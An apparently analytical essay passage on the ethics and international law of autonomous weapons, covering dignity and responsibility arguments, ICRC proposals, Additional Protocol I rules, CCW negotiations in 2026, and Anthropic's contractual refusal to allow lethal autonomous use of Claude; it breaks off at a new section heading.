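In 2016 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur who had earlier called for a moratorium, told a CCW meeting that letting machines decide when to use force reduces people to objects, to "zeros and ones in the digital scopes of weapons". His argument applies even to soldiers whom an army may lawfully kill. A sniper who shoots an enemy soldier has looked at him and decided to fire, whereas a drone matches his shape and body heat to a stored profile. The soldier dies either way, but in Heyns's view the army that used the drone has also violated his dignity.

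In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro reached a similar conclusion by comparing killing with a trial. A court has to consider the case before it, and a machine that printed the correct verdict would not have done so. Asaro argued that taking a life also requires human judgement, which people have a duty not to delegate to a machine. A more accurate machine would still not be exercising human judgement, so his objection would apply to it too.

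Heyns also objected that these weapons cannot consider whether there is another way out. A better weapon might be able to, for example by waiting when it calculates that a patrol could capture the man instead. His objection that no human has deliberately chosen to kill this person would still apply.

The best reply to the dignity argument is that soldiers already die without anyone considering them individually. A gunner who shells a trench does not see the men in it, and a pilot who bombs a barracks does not know who is inside. If dignity requires somebody to consider each victim, much ordinary warfare violates it. Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons are not unique in compromising dignity and that their critics should not rely on dignity alone.

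A defender of the argument can answer that the gunner at least chose that trench at that moment. The ICRC said in 2018 that the user of an autonomous weapon specifies a type of target, an area and a period, such as armoured vehicles of a certain kind within the next hour, but not a particular vehicle. This difference is real but one of degree. A commander who sends a drone over one trench for two minutes may have decided more about who will die than a gunner who fires at a map square all night. The dignity argument is therefore stronger against a weapon that searches a province for a day than against one that searches a single field.

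In a 2021 paper, the ICRC says that removing human agency also removes restraint, since a person may show mercy by not shooting even when the law would allow it. Suppose soldiers spare one in ten of the enemies they could lawfully kill. A weapon that attacked every lawful target would kill more people, but engineers could make it spare one in ten at random. A critic satisfied by that change was concerned about the number of deaths, while one who replies that sparing people at random is not mercy has an objection in principle.

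### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made two arguments against autonomous weapons. One is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules a programmer could write down. This objection is conditional, because how moral judgement works would not matter if the weapon made decisions as well as the best soldiers. It is also less clear how the objection applies to a learning system, whose developers do not write its rules.

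Their other argument applies even to a machine that always makes the correct decision. A racist might join the army to kill members of an ethnic group he hates, yet kill only people the law permits him to kill. He would make no errors, but many people would still think it wrong to send him if the army could send somebody else. Since his targets are lawful, the problem must be his reasons for killing. An autonomous weapon has no moral reasons, and Purves and his co-authors think its killings are defective in a similar way.

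One reply to the objection that autonomous weapons cannot act for good reasons is that a weapon, such as a bullet, does not need reasons because the person who uses it has them. A machine sophisticated enough to count as an agent might be able to act for good reasons. The objection therefore applies only to machines between these two, which make choices their commander has not made but have no reasons for them. Present target-recognition software arguably fits that description, since the commander has a reason to attack tanks but none for attacking one tank before another.

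A harder question is how much reasons matter when lives are at stake. Suppose besieged villagers could choose between two snipers to fight the invaders in their streets. One is hateful but would never hit a villager, and the other is decent but would hit a villager with one shot in twenty. Most villagers would surely choose the hateful sniper. The right-reasons argument may still favour a human soldier over an equally accurate machine, but in the test the machine is more accurate.

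### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow thinks the ethical case for letting weapons choose targets, at least in restricted settings, is stronger than critics have typically acknowledged, but he still defends the intuition that there is something wrong with doing so. In his view, soldiers owe respect even to the enemies they kill, and respect requires a relationship between persons. A soldier who fires at an enemy soldier responds to him as a person, but when a machine selects the target, nobody has that relationship with the person targeted.

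Sparrow also appeals to public attitudes. He argues that because many people find the idea of killer robots revolting, an army that used them would show disrespect for humanity, whatever its officers intended. Similarly, mutilating an enemy's corpse cannot hurt him, but almost everyone understands it as contempt.

Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow*, call the contrast between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory, because it is hard to see how a cruise missile or an artillery barrage conveys respect to the people underneath. They also argue that if an army may permissibly send soldiers but expects to kill fewer civilians with autonomous weapons, using the weapons would be consistent with an intuitive understanding of respect. Both had defended the right-reasons argument a year earlier, so even people who object to autonomous weapons in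 principle disagree about what the principle is.

Sparrow could answer that an army's duty to respect enemy soldiers is separate from its duties to civilians, so saving civilians cannot make up for failing to respect soldiers. The law of war contains duties of this kind. For example, an army may not kill prisoners, even if guarding them takes soldiers away from protecting a town.

The appeal to revulsion is weaker. It would still apply to weapons that performed perfectly, but it would lapse if people came to see autonomous weapons as no stranger than guided missiles. Some of the revulsion may also come from expecting the weapons to malfunction, and that part would fade as evidence of their reliability grew. An army would also need a strong justification for letting civilians die to avoid offending the public.

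Sparrow concludes that the theoretical basis for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but strong enough to support a ban on developing and deploying them. Someone else could accept his argument without supporting a ban, because an objection in principle need not be absolute. They might believe that a machine wrongs every soldier it kills and still use one to save a hundred civilians. The test makes this choice harder to avoid, because if the weapon makes fewer errors than any soldier, refusing to use it means accepting more wrongful deaths.

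### Two versions of the responsibility argument

The argument from the responsibility gap can be conditional on how a weapon behaves or a matter of principle. Human Rights Watch's version is mostly conditional. The organization worries that a weapon might unforeseeably attack civilians and leave nobody criminally responsible, but a weapon that never did this would leave no such crime. Simpson and Müller's reply that some malfunctions are tolerable addresses this version.

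Another version of the claim is that somebody must have intended each particular death. The ICRC explained in 2018 that some people think a commander is morally responsible for an attack only if her intention is directly linked to its outcome. This objection covers lawful killings as well as mistakes, so it would still apply to a weapon that performed perfectly.

### What each objection covers

The two kinds of objection can lead to different policies for the same weapon. In the table, "the conditional objection" refers to the five-premise argument, and "the objection in principle" refers to the view that a machine should not decide to kill a person.

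| | Conditional objection | Objection in principle |
|---|---|---|
| What evidence would defeat it? | Good evidence of how the system behaves in new situations | None about performance; only a moral argument could |
| How long does it last? | Until that evidence exists | Indefinitely |
| Does it cover rule-based weapons such as mines? | Mostly not, because people can foresee how a pressure plate behaves | Yes, if a person can trigger them |
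| Does it cover attacks on objects? | Yes, because the system may mistake an ambulance for a tank | Not if the object is unoccupied and nobody is near it |
| Does it cover learning systems that only advise? | Yes, if people rely on the advice | Not while a person really makes the decision |
| Which policy follows? | Withhold the system and test it, or restrict its use | Ban machines from targeting people, whatever the tests show |

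Mines are autonomous but do not learn, so they are a useful check on whether someone's objection is about learning. A person who thinks machines should not decide who dies has as much reason to object to a mine as to a drone with a neural network. If they object only to the drone, their concern is probably about how it might behave.

The objection in principle is harder to apply to weapons that target objects. A gun that shoots down an incoming missile kills nobody, but a drone that destroys a tank usually kills its crew. The ICRC's 2021 paper says that the ethical concerns apply to any autonomous weapon that endangers people and are most acute for weapons that target people directly. But soldiers have the same dignity inside a tank as outside it. A defender of the objection can reply that the drone targets the tank rather than the crew, though the crew may not think this difference matters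 much.

Whether the objection in principle applies to an advisory system depends on what the human does. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* holds that people keep their respect for those affected to the extent that humans still make the decision to kill. An officer who studies the imagery for ten minutes has clearly made that decision, but one who approves a target every ten seconds because the system recommends it may not have, in which case the objection could apply.

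### The Red Cross's two prohibitions

Since 2021, the ICRC has asked states for two separate prohibitions, one on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and one on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. The ICRC would allow other autonomous weapons only with restrictions on their use.

The prohibition on unpredictable weapons is conditional as worded, since it would no longer cover a weapon that people learned to understand and predict. But good test results might not be enough. In its longer position paper, the ICRC finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of a swarm of machines whose joint behaviour engineers can describe only through probabilities. A critic could reply that gunners also know only the probability that a shell will land within a certain distance of its target.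 In Knight's terms, a swarm with a well-established error rate presents a risk, not an uncertainty, and it isn't obvious why a commander should need more than that.

The ICRC's reasons for the prohibition on targeting people have varied. In 2021 it put "ethical considerations to safeguard humanity" ahead of the rules protecting civilians and soldiers who can no longer fight. The background paper described such attacks as "death by algorithm". The later position paper mentions the significant risk of violating the law before it mentions that the weapons are ethically unacceptable, and its detailed analysis does not cover ethics.

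In August 2026 the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to prohibit these weapons "in all circumstances". It gave three specific reasons:

- The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians and on wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers.
- Police and other security forces might use the weapons, although human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort.
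- States and armed groups might acquire, modify or misuse the weapons, and criminals or terrorists might get hold of them.

None of these reasons implies that killing by machine is wrong in itself. The risk of unlawful attacks would disappear if the weapon recognised civilians and surrendering soldiers perfectly. The concern about policing would shrink if the weapon could also judge when force was necessary. Better performance would not remove the danger of misuse and might increase it, since an accurate weapon is more useful to an assassin. But that danger depends on who gets the weapon and what they do with it, so evidence about people's behaviour could still change the conclusion.

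A flat ban can therefore rest on conditional grounds. A town might ban all lorries from a weak bridge, even though some could cross safely, because nobody can weigh each one. Human Rights Watch defends a ban on autonomous weapons in a similar way. It points out that supporters of cluster munitions used to defend them by describing lawful strikes on isolated desert targets, but armies then used them in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. If armies rarely keep to the safe cases, a rule that permits only those cases may protect fewer people than a ban.

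The conditional grounds also explain the scope of the ICRC's proposal better than the ethical ones do. The proposed ban covers weapons whose target profile represents a person, but a drone that attacks tanks could remain lawful even though it kills their crews. This distinction is hard to justify by dignity alone, but it makes more sense if the concern is error, because a tank has a distinctive shape and remains a military target, whereas a soldier can drop his rifle and surrender. The 1997 landmine treaty makes a similar distinction, banning mines that people set off but not those designed for vehicles.

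The August paper does not show that the ICRC has given up its ethical objection. The paper still refers to ethical concerns in general terms, and an ICRC advocacy paper from June 2026 lists the delegation of life-and-death decisions to machines separately from the humanitarian and legal problems. The August paper may have relied on the risk of unlawful harm because it was for diplomats negotiating a legal text, and the ICRC had observed in 2018 that many states are more comfortable discussing law than ethics.

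### Uncertainty that never goes away

A conditional objection can be permanent in practice. Suppose an enemy keeps inventing decoys, so that 2% of engagements always fall outside the tested conditions. By the earlier calculation, no number of ordinary trials would bring the upper bound on the failure rate below 2%. An army that required a bound of 1% would never deploy the system, just as if it had accepted an objection in principle.

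The two objections still differ in what they allow. The conditional objection might lapse on the open sea, where far fewer situations are untested. It might also lapse on land if the army learned that its soldiers attacked the wrong target 3% of the time. Someone who thinks machines should not decide to kill people would reject both uses against people.

A good way to identify someone's objection is to ask what result would change their mind. Someone who answers "three hundred clean trials in smoke and snow" has a conditional objection. Someone who says that no result could be enough may object in principle, or may be following maximin.

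### Moral uncertainty

A minister may also be unsure whether autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, and it differs from uncertainty about what a system will do. She might be 99% sure that a drone will attack only lawful targets, but 20% sure that killing by machine wrongs its victims. More trials could make her surer about the drone's targeting, but they would not provide evidence about whether killing by machine wrongs its victims.

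One proposal is to treat moral doubt like any other and weigh the possible wrongs by their probabilities. Suppose a weapon that makes no errors would save 10 civilians in a campaign and kill 200 enemy soldiers whom the army's own troops would otherwise have killed. Let *k* be how bad the extra wrong of each machine killing would be, if it is a wrong at all, compared with a civilian death. The expected extra wrong is:

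0.2 × 200 × *k* = 40*k*

This is more than 10 when *k* is above 0.25. So the minister would withhold the weapon if she thought the extra wrong was more than a quarter as bad as a civilian death, even though she thinks the objection is probably mistaken. If she gave the objection only a 5% chance of being right, *k* would have to be above 1.

The calculation shows that a moral view can matter to someone who mostly rejects it. Its weakness is that no experiment measures *k*, and people who believe that machines must never kill may refuse to express the wrong as a number of deaths. Treating their view as infinitely important would let it decide every case, however unlikely the minister thought it was to be true.

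Confusing a moral objection to autonomous weapons with doubt about their reliability leads to bad decisions. A minister who feels uneasy about such weapons in principle might describe her unease as a worry about reliability and order another year of trials. If the trials succeeded, she would be just as uneasy, and the army would have waited a year for results that did not address her objection.

### Why campaigners moved towards principle

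The political scientist Berenike Prem, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva, describes how campaigners for a ban changed their argument. Campaigns against other weapons could usually show photographs of victims, survivors' testimony and statistics. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had none of these, and the nature and degree of the threat were highly uncertain. Opponents of a ban used this to argue against "hasty decisions". They asked for more research and said better technology might allow the weapons to comply with the law.

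Prem argues that campaigners made their own task harder. Talk of killer robots attracted attention, but it also made the weapons sound like science fiction, which helped governments that called regulation premature. Some governments defined autonomy so strictly that no existing weapon qualified. Campaigners responded partly by pointing to weapons already in use. They also gradually shifted from arguing about the likely consequences of autonomous weapons to arguing that killing people based on sensor data would be wrong in itself, even if the weapons could tell civilians from combatants.

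The change was probably in emphasis. Human Rights Watch was already using both kinds of argument in 2016, when it warned about unlawful attacks and said the weapons would cross a "moral threshold". Heyns had raised the issue of dignity in 2013.

A government can accept an argument from consequences without sharing the campaigners' moral views. But this approach risks delay, because opponents can always ask for more data. In the CCW, which traditionally decides by consensus, they can also keep the talks going while blocking any substantial result. Campaigners who argue only that the weapons are unreliable could also lose their case if the weapons improve.

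An argument from principle does not depend on data, so trial results can neither refute nor strengthen it. But a government that sees nothing special about killing by machine has no reason to accept it. The argument also applies less to software that only advises, even if bad advice kills more people than autonomous weapons do. And if the weapons make fewer mistakes than soldiers, its supporters have to explain why civilians should face the soldiers instead.

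Campaigners who use both arguments avoid depending on either one, but they can look insincere if they stress malfunctions until a weapon passes its tests and only then bring up dignity. They can reduce that risk by saying from the start which objections better evidence would remove. In August 2026, the ICRC instead relied on the argument about unlawful harm, so a government that claims its weapon can recognise surrender has grounds to ask for an exemption. The ICRC would then have to dispute the test results or return to the ethical argument it made in 2021.

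## How the law of war treats weapons whose effects cannot be predicted

Governments must obey international humanitarian law whatever their moral views on autonomous weapons. That law already applies to these weapons, although states have not agreed on rules written specifically for them (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that added to the Geneva Conventions. Several of its articles depend on what an attacker can foresee.

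### Four rules that depend on foresight

Article 51 bans indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military target or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. Ordinary inaccuracy does not violate the ban, since any shell can miss. In 2007 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, partly over rockets his forces had fired at Zagreb in 1995. At that range the rockets could land about a kilometre off target, and the tribunal found that they could not hit a specific target in the city. They were indiscriminate even though engineers knew how widely they would scatter. Firing them at a tank column in an empty desert might have been lawful.

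A learning drone may hit within a metre of whatever it selects, but nobody can be sure that it will select a tank. An accurate strike does not satisfy Article 51 if the software has selected the wrong vehicle.

Article 51 also bans attacks that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. The test is what the attacker could expect beforehand, so unforeseeable harm does not break the rule. But a commander who doesn't know which tank a drone will attack, or when, can't easily predict whether civilians will be nearby.

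Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one. The article sets no threshold for doubt, and armies could hardly fight if the slightest doubt were enough. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule applies only where substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information.

A network can produce a confidence score, but the score is only useful if it matches how often the network is right. Suppose an army lets a drone attack a person only when the network estimates at least a 95% chance that he is a fighter. In tests, 95 of every 100 people with such a score were fighters. In a district where farmers carry long tools on their shoulders, only 60 of every 100 might be fighters, even though the network still gives them scores of 95%. A soldier who had never seen such tools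 might notice that he was unsure, but the drone would attack because its score would not reflect the greater uncertainty.

Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. Protocol III to the CCW, on incendiary weapons, defines feasible precautions as those that are practicable in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Whether an army may use a weapon therefore depends partly on what alternatives it has. An army that has a remotely piloted drone may have to use it instead of a learning system, unless enemy jamming makes that unfeasible.

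Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. An army that launches a loitering munition it cannot recall gives up much of its ability to do so, sometimes hours before the strike.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies before a weapon is used. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol explains that reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use and need not foresee every possible misuse, since almost any weapon can be misused. This is difficult for a learning system because its normal use in war includes situations that nobody expected.

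| Rule | What somebody has to judge | How much uncertainty it tolerates | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate attacks (Article 51) | Whether the attacker can direct the weapon at a military target and limit its effects | Ordinary inaccuracy, depending on where civilians are | All sides in a conflict, through customary law |
| Doubt about status (Article 50) | Whether a person is a civilian | Some, but states have not agreed how much | Parties to the Protocol; others dispute its exact scope |
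| Precautions (Article 57) | Whether the target is military and which weapon would harm fewest civilians | Whatever is left after every feasible check, if no real doubt about the target remains | All sides, through customary law |
| Weapons review (Article 36) | Whether the expected use would be illegal | No stated limit; each state sets its own standard | Parties to the Protocol; its customary status is disputed |

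Customary law consists of rules that states follow because they regard them as legally binding. It covers even countries that never joined Protocol I, such as the United States, Israel, India and Turkey. More than 170 states are parties to the treaty. The United States has nevertheless reviewed weapons under its own rules since 1974, and in 2023 it revised its law of war manual to require commanders to presume people are civilians unless the available information indicates otherwise.

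Membership in the Protocol is also a poor guide to whether a state reviews its weapons effectively. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the CCW talks, Ukraine pointed out that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures while some parties have none.

### Reviewing a system that changes after approval

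Article 36 reviews work best for a weapon that stays the same. A reviewer who approves a rifle can assume that next year's rifles will behave like this year's. If developers retrain a target-recognition network every month, the army could soon be using a version that no reviewer has examined.

Reviewing every change would be safest but slow, and many changes have no legal significance, so the Geneva negotiators looked for a threshold. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the CCW expert group's working draft as of 18 December 2025, states should review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. In the debate that followed, the United Kingdom preferred "material", which weapons lawyers already use. Ukraine opposed merging this duty with the one on new weapons because it saw separate treatment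 of modified systems as a safeguard against misuse.

Whichever word states choose for the threshold, somebody has to find out whether a change crosses it, and the overall score may not be enough to tell. Suppose the approved version of a network made 30 errors in 3,000 test cases, and in all of them it mistook one type of lorry for another. The retrained version also makes 30 errors, but it mistakes ambulances for troop carriers. Both versions are 99% accurate, yet a reviewer who knew about the ambulances might refuse to approve the second. Reviewers therefore have to compare the kinds of error as well as their number.

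One practical method would be to approve a frozen version together with a fixed set of tests. The army could install a new version without a full review if that version made no new type of error against protected people or objects in those tests. The tests would catch errors involving ambulances only if they included ambulances, and reviewers would have to add cases whenever the enemy or the terrain changed.

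A weapon that keeps learning in the field is harder still to review, because there is no new version to test before use. The reviewer would have to approve the way the weapon learns without knowing what it will learn. The December draft dealt with part of this problem by asking states to ensure that a weapon could not significantly modify its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. A drone with orders to attack tanks in one valley for an hour could not switch to attacking lorries, or move to the next valley, without that intervention.

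But what the drone recognizes as a tank could change even if its orders on target type, area and time limit stayed the same. If it learned from the battlefield that vehicles under camouflage nets are usually tanks, it might start attacking tractors that farmers had covered against the sun. The separate clause on reviewing modifications would have to cover such a case, and in practice that would probably mean freezing the recognition software between reviews.

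The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, was issued in 2012 and replaced by a new version on 25 January 2023. The new version requires testers to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If machine learning changes how the system operates, it must be tested again.

The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires that they let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Some operator-supervised defensive systems are exempt from this approval, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

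The repeated testing is the most useful part for someone who relies on the five premises, because it makes approval depend on current evidence. But the directive sets no maximum failure rate for a weapon. It is also department policy, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress or any other country.

### What happened to the Geneva text

The CCW's expert group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft elements of a possible international instrument. It worked by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 parties could block any sentence in the draft.

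The December draft prohibited states from using a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances of use. On the natural reading, a weapon must meet both conditions. The rule might therefore exclude a drone that nobody can call back, because its effects cannot be limited, or a drone confined to one square kilometre, because nobody can anticipate what it will attack there. Article 51 mentions only limiting effects, so the reference to anticipating them was new. But the draft tied both conditions to what the law already requires, so lawyers could still disagree about whether it added anything.

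Under other clauses, states should restrict use by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and by making sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time.

By July 2026 the group had a draft final report, which the ICRC analysed in August. Paragraph 32 kept the prohibition on effects that cannot be anticipated and limited. Paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Traceability roughly means that investigators can reconstruct how the system was built and how it reached an output. The ICRC called both paragraphs essential and argued that together they implement the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

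The ICRC also regretted that the July draft had dropped an earlier restriction to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Its reason concerns unpredictable changes in a target's legal status rather than in the weapon's behaviour. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries soldiers and stops being one when they get off. If an army activates a weapon while the soldiers are aboard, the weapon could identify the bus correctly and still attack it unlawfully after they leave.

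The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September. Several delegations disliked the unqualified word "predictable", and Singapore, citing France and Australia, wanted "adequately" or "sufficiently" restored before it. On 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, circulated a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not consider such terms to be agreed legal terms, but he kept the paragraph, with clarifications, because so many others valued it. He removed a separate paragraph on manufacturing and transferring weapons that could not comply with the law, because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language and "should" might have weakened states' existing duties.

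The next afternoon, before the group adopted the report, Turkey said that the text would not create new legal obligations, according to the United Nations transcript. It took the word "must", in paragraph 32 and elsewhere in the draft, to repeat duties that each state already had. As a country that is not a party to Protocol I, it also refused to accept that the wording reflected settled customary law. On that reading, paragraph 32 could not require Turkey to withhold any weapon that it was free to use before.

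The group adopted its final report that night, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes. The next table compares the December draft with what delegates and Human Rights Watch said about the final report.

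| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final report, by their accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | Use prohibited | Restrictions remain |
| Effects that cannot be anticipated and limited | Use prohibited | Brazil: falls short of recognising this prohibition |
| Predictability and reliability | Not mentioned by name | Added in 2026, then removed |
| Understanding of a weapon's effects | States should ensure that users understand them | The chair: it must be possible to understand them |
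| Changes a system makes to its own mission parameters | Human intervention needed for significant changes | France: missing |
| Reviews of modified systems | Needed after changes with a significant impact | France: missing; United States: needs more time |

So paragraph 39(c) lost the terms that the ICRC had considered essential but kept a weaker requirement about understanding. What happened to paragraph 32 is less clear. Turkey was still citing a version with "must" on the last afternoon, and Brazil's complaint a few days later could mean either that the group deleted the prohibition or that it weakened the wording. Brazil also said that every earlier version had referred to predictability and reliability, which is not true of the December draft.

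Austria complained to the United Nations preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced the changes at the last minute, that important paragraphs were missing, and that some of the changes to three years' work were fundamental. It still wanted negotiations to start from the resulting text. Germany, which had also hoped for more, called the outcome excellent given how far apart the states had been.

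The CCW's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, had to decide what to do next. Before it began, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Human Rights Watch cites a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots in which 70 of the convention's parties supported negotiating binding rules, a majority but not a consensus. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The expert group now has two years to draft an instrument, and Anews reports that it will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

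Singapore gave the best argument for patience in September, when it said that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states that build these weapons stayed outside it. Austria answered that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle anything. The compromise solves neither problem, because the group must now produce a text but the same states can still block it. Until those states agree, the existing rules and each country's own policies determine which learning systems an army may use.

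### What "adequately predictable" could mean

The deleted words may well return in the next two years, because the ICRC still wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. The United Kingdom pointed out at the September session that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, although engineers use them widely. Adding "adequately" makes the requirement more reasonable but doesn't establish which weapons a reviewer should reject.

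The risk matrix that Blanchard and colleagues propose for regulating autonomous weapons could supply a standard. A risk matrix is a grid that rates each combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. A reviewer might reject weapons rated "high" and allow those rated "low". Blanchard and colleagues also adjust the rating when background knowledge is weak. Two weapons with the same estimated likelihood of harm can therefore get different ratings if one estimate comes from a long record and the other is mostly guesswork. Expected loss, by contrast, does not reflect how much evidence supports a probability.

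A rule based on the matrix would have to specify whether a likelihood applies to each mission or to a series of missions. The matrix gives a "low" rating to a major harm with a likelihood of up to 20%. Suppose the harm is a strike on a crowded bus. If the 20% applies to each mission and the missions are independent, the chance of at least one such strike in ten missions is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If it applies to all ten missions together, the chance per mission is about 2.2%.

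Even a 20% chance of failure over a whole campaign can be high. In the invented campaign, it brings the expected deaths under full deployment to 56, compared with 50 under the existing weapons. If the system's failure counted as a major harm, its risk would be classed as "low" even though deploying it was expected to kill more people than using the existing weapons.

The band is also too wide to show the benefit of better testing. The drone in the earlier calculation had an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate in tested conditions and 2.1% once the untested 2% of engagements were included. Both figures are below 20%, so they would get the same rating on the likelihood axis. Reviewers would have to rely almost entirely on the correction for weak knowledge to separate a well-tested drone from a poorly tested one, and they would need to agree on how large that correction should be.

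Blanchard and colleagues think many kinds of stakeholder should deliberate over the matrix's tolerance levels, but they acknowledge that it is hard to define the global community that would take part. A government that buys a weapon and villagers who live under its flight path might disagree widely about what counts as "low". Blanchard and colleagues do not offer the matrix as a finished legal standard, and it is more useful for making people state their assumptions about likelihood, severity and evidence than for deciding whether a particular weapon is lawful.

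Australia's suggestion in September may be easier to apply. Australia proposed that systems be predictable enough to inform human judgement and to keep the weapon's effects within the law. What counts as "adequately" predictable then depends on the decision somebody has to make. A naval officer defending a ship against missiles mainly needs to know how often the system fires at aircraft that are not attacking. An officer sending a drone into a town needs much more evidence, because she has to know how it treats ambulances, people with tools and people who are surrendering.

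### Which systems the law already keeps out of use

Existing law contains no general rule that a weapon is illegal because nobody can predict exactly what it will do. The closest rule is in Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, which prohibits attacks using weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. The ICRC's view that this covers effects nobody can anticipate is plausible, since unforeseen effects are usually hard to limit. But sometimes they can be limited. For example, a drone with a small warhead that is reliably confined to an empty stretch of desert can do little harm to civilians, however strangely it behaves.

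Few learning systems are therefore likely to be illegal in all circumstances. A system would be if its users could not direct it at military targets or limit its effects in any realistic setting. An example is a swarm that attacks every kind of moving vehicle and that nobody can confine or switch off.

Much more often, the law rules out a particular use of a weapon. An army that sends an anti-personnel drone into an inhabited town without evidence of how it classifies people there would struggle to show that it had done everything feasible to verify its targets, and could not show that the drone would treat doubtful cases as civilians. The army should withhold the drone from that town until it has that evidence, whatever the Geneva group decides. The same software might be lawful in a ship's defences on the open sea, where there are few people to misclassify and an operator can step in.

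Article 36 gives parties to Protocol I another reason to hold back a system that has changed. If an update or learning in the field has altered how a weapon selects targets, the earlier approval no longer shows that its use would be legal. The natural way to apply the article is to treat the altered weapon as new, but states did not agree on this in September, so they remain free to set a looser threshold for a new review. Reviews are mostly secret, and the ministry that wants the weapon usually conducts them, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a state has held a system back.

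The law can also favour deployment. Article 57 requires attackers to choose weapons with a view to minimising civilian harm. If an army had both a learning system and artillery available, and good evidence that the system hit fewer civilians in a certain kind of attack, a commander who chose the artillery would need to explain why. If the system's behaviour is too uncertain to show such an advantage, the commander cannot rely on it.

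Software that only advises is mostly outside these debates. The Geneva text and Directive 3000.09 concern weapons, and lawyers disagree about whether an advisory program counts as a "means or method of warfare" that needs review under Article 36. But Article 57 binds the officer who acts on the advice. If a program lists a house as a command post, she must check the listing against other intelligence if she has time, however well the program has performed before.

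## A supplier's refusal: Anthropic and the US Department of War

A company that builds a learning system can also keep it out of some military uses by writing limits into its contracts. Anthropic did this with Claude, its language model, which US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of War, as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic opposes such surveillance mainly to protect civil liberties. In February 2026 the Department gave Anthropic three days to drop both limits, and Anthropic refused.

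### The demand and the refusal

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

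On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and did not say that its models were unsafe. But he said the Department had other suppliers, who would never have a veto over it.

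Amodei published his answer on 26 February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that today's frontier AI systems (the most capable general models) are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", though such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense". He said he had offered joint research to make the systems more reliable, but the Department had not accepted. He also said Anthropic would help the Department switch to another supplier if it preferred one.

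The Department has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore mostly about who would decide whether to allow these uses if the Department later changed its mind. The limit also depended on the Department keeping its word, because Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts or alter a model the Department had already installed.

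### Anthropic's argument step by step

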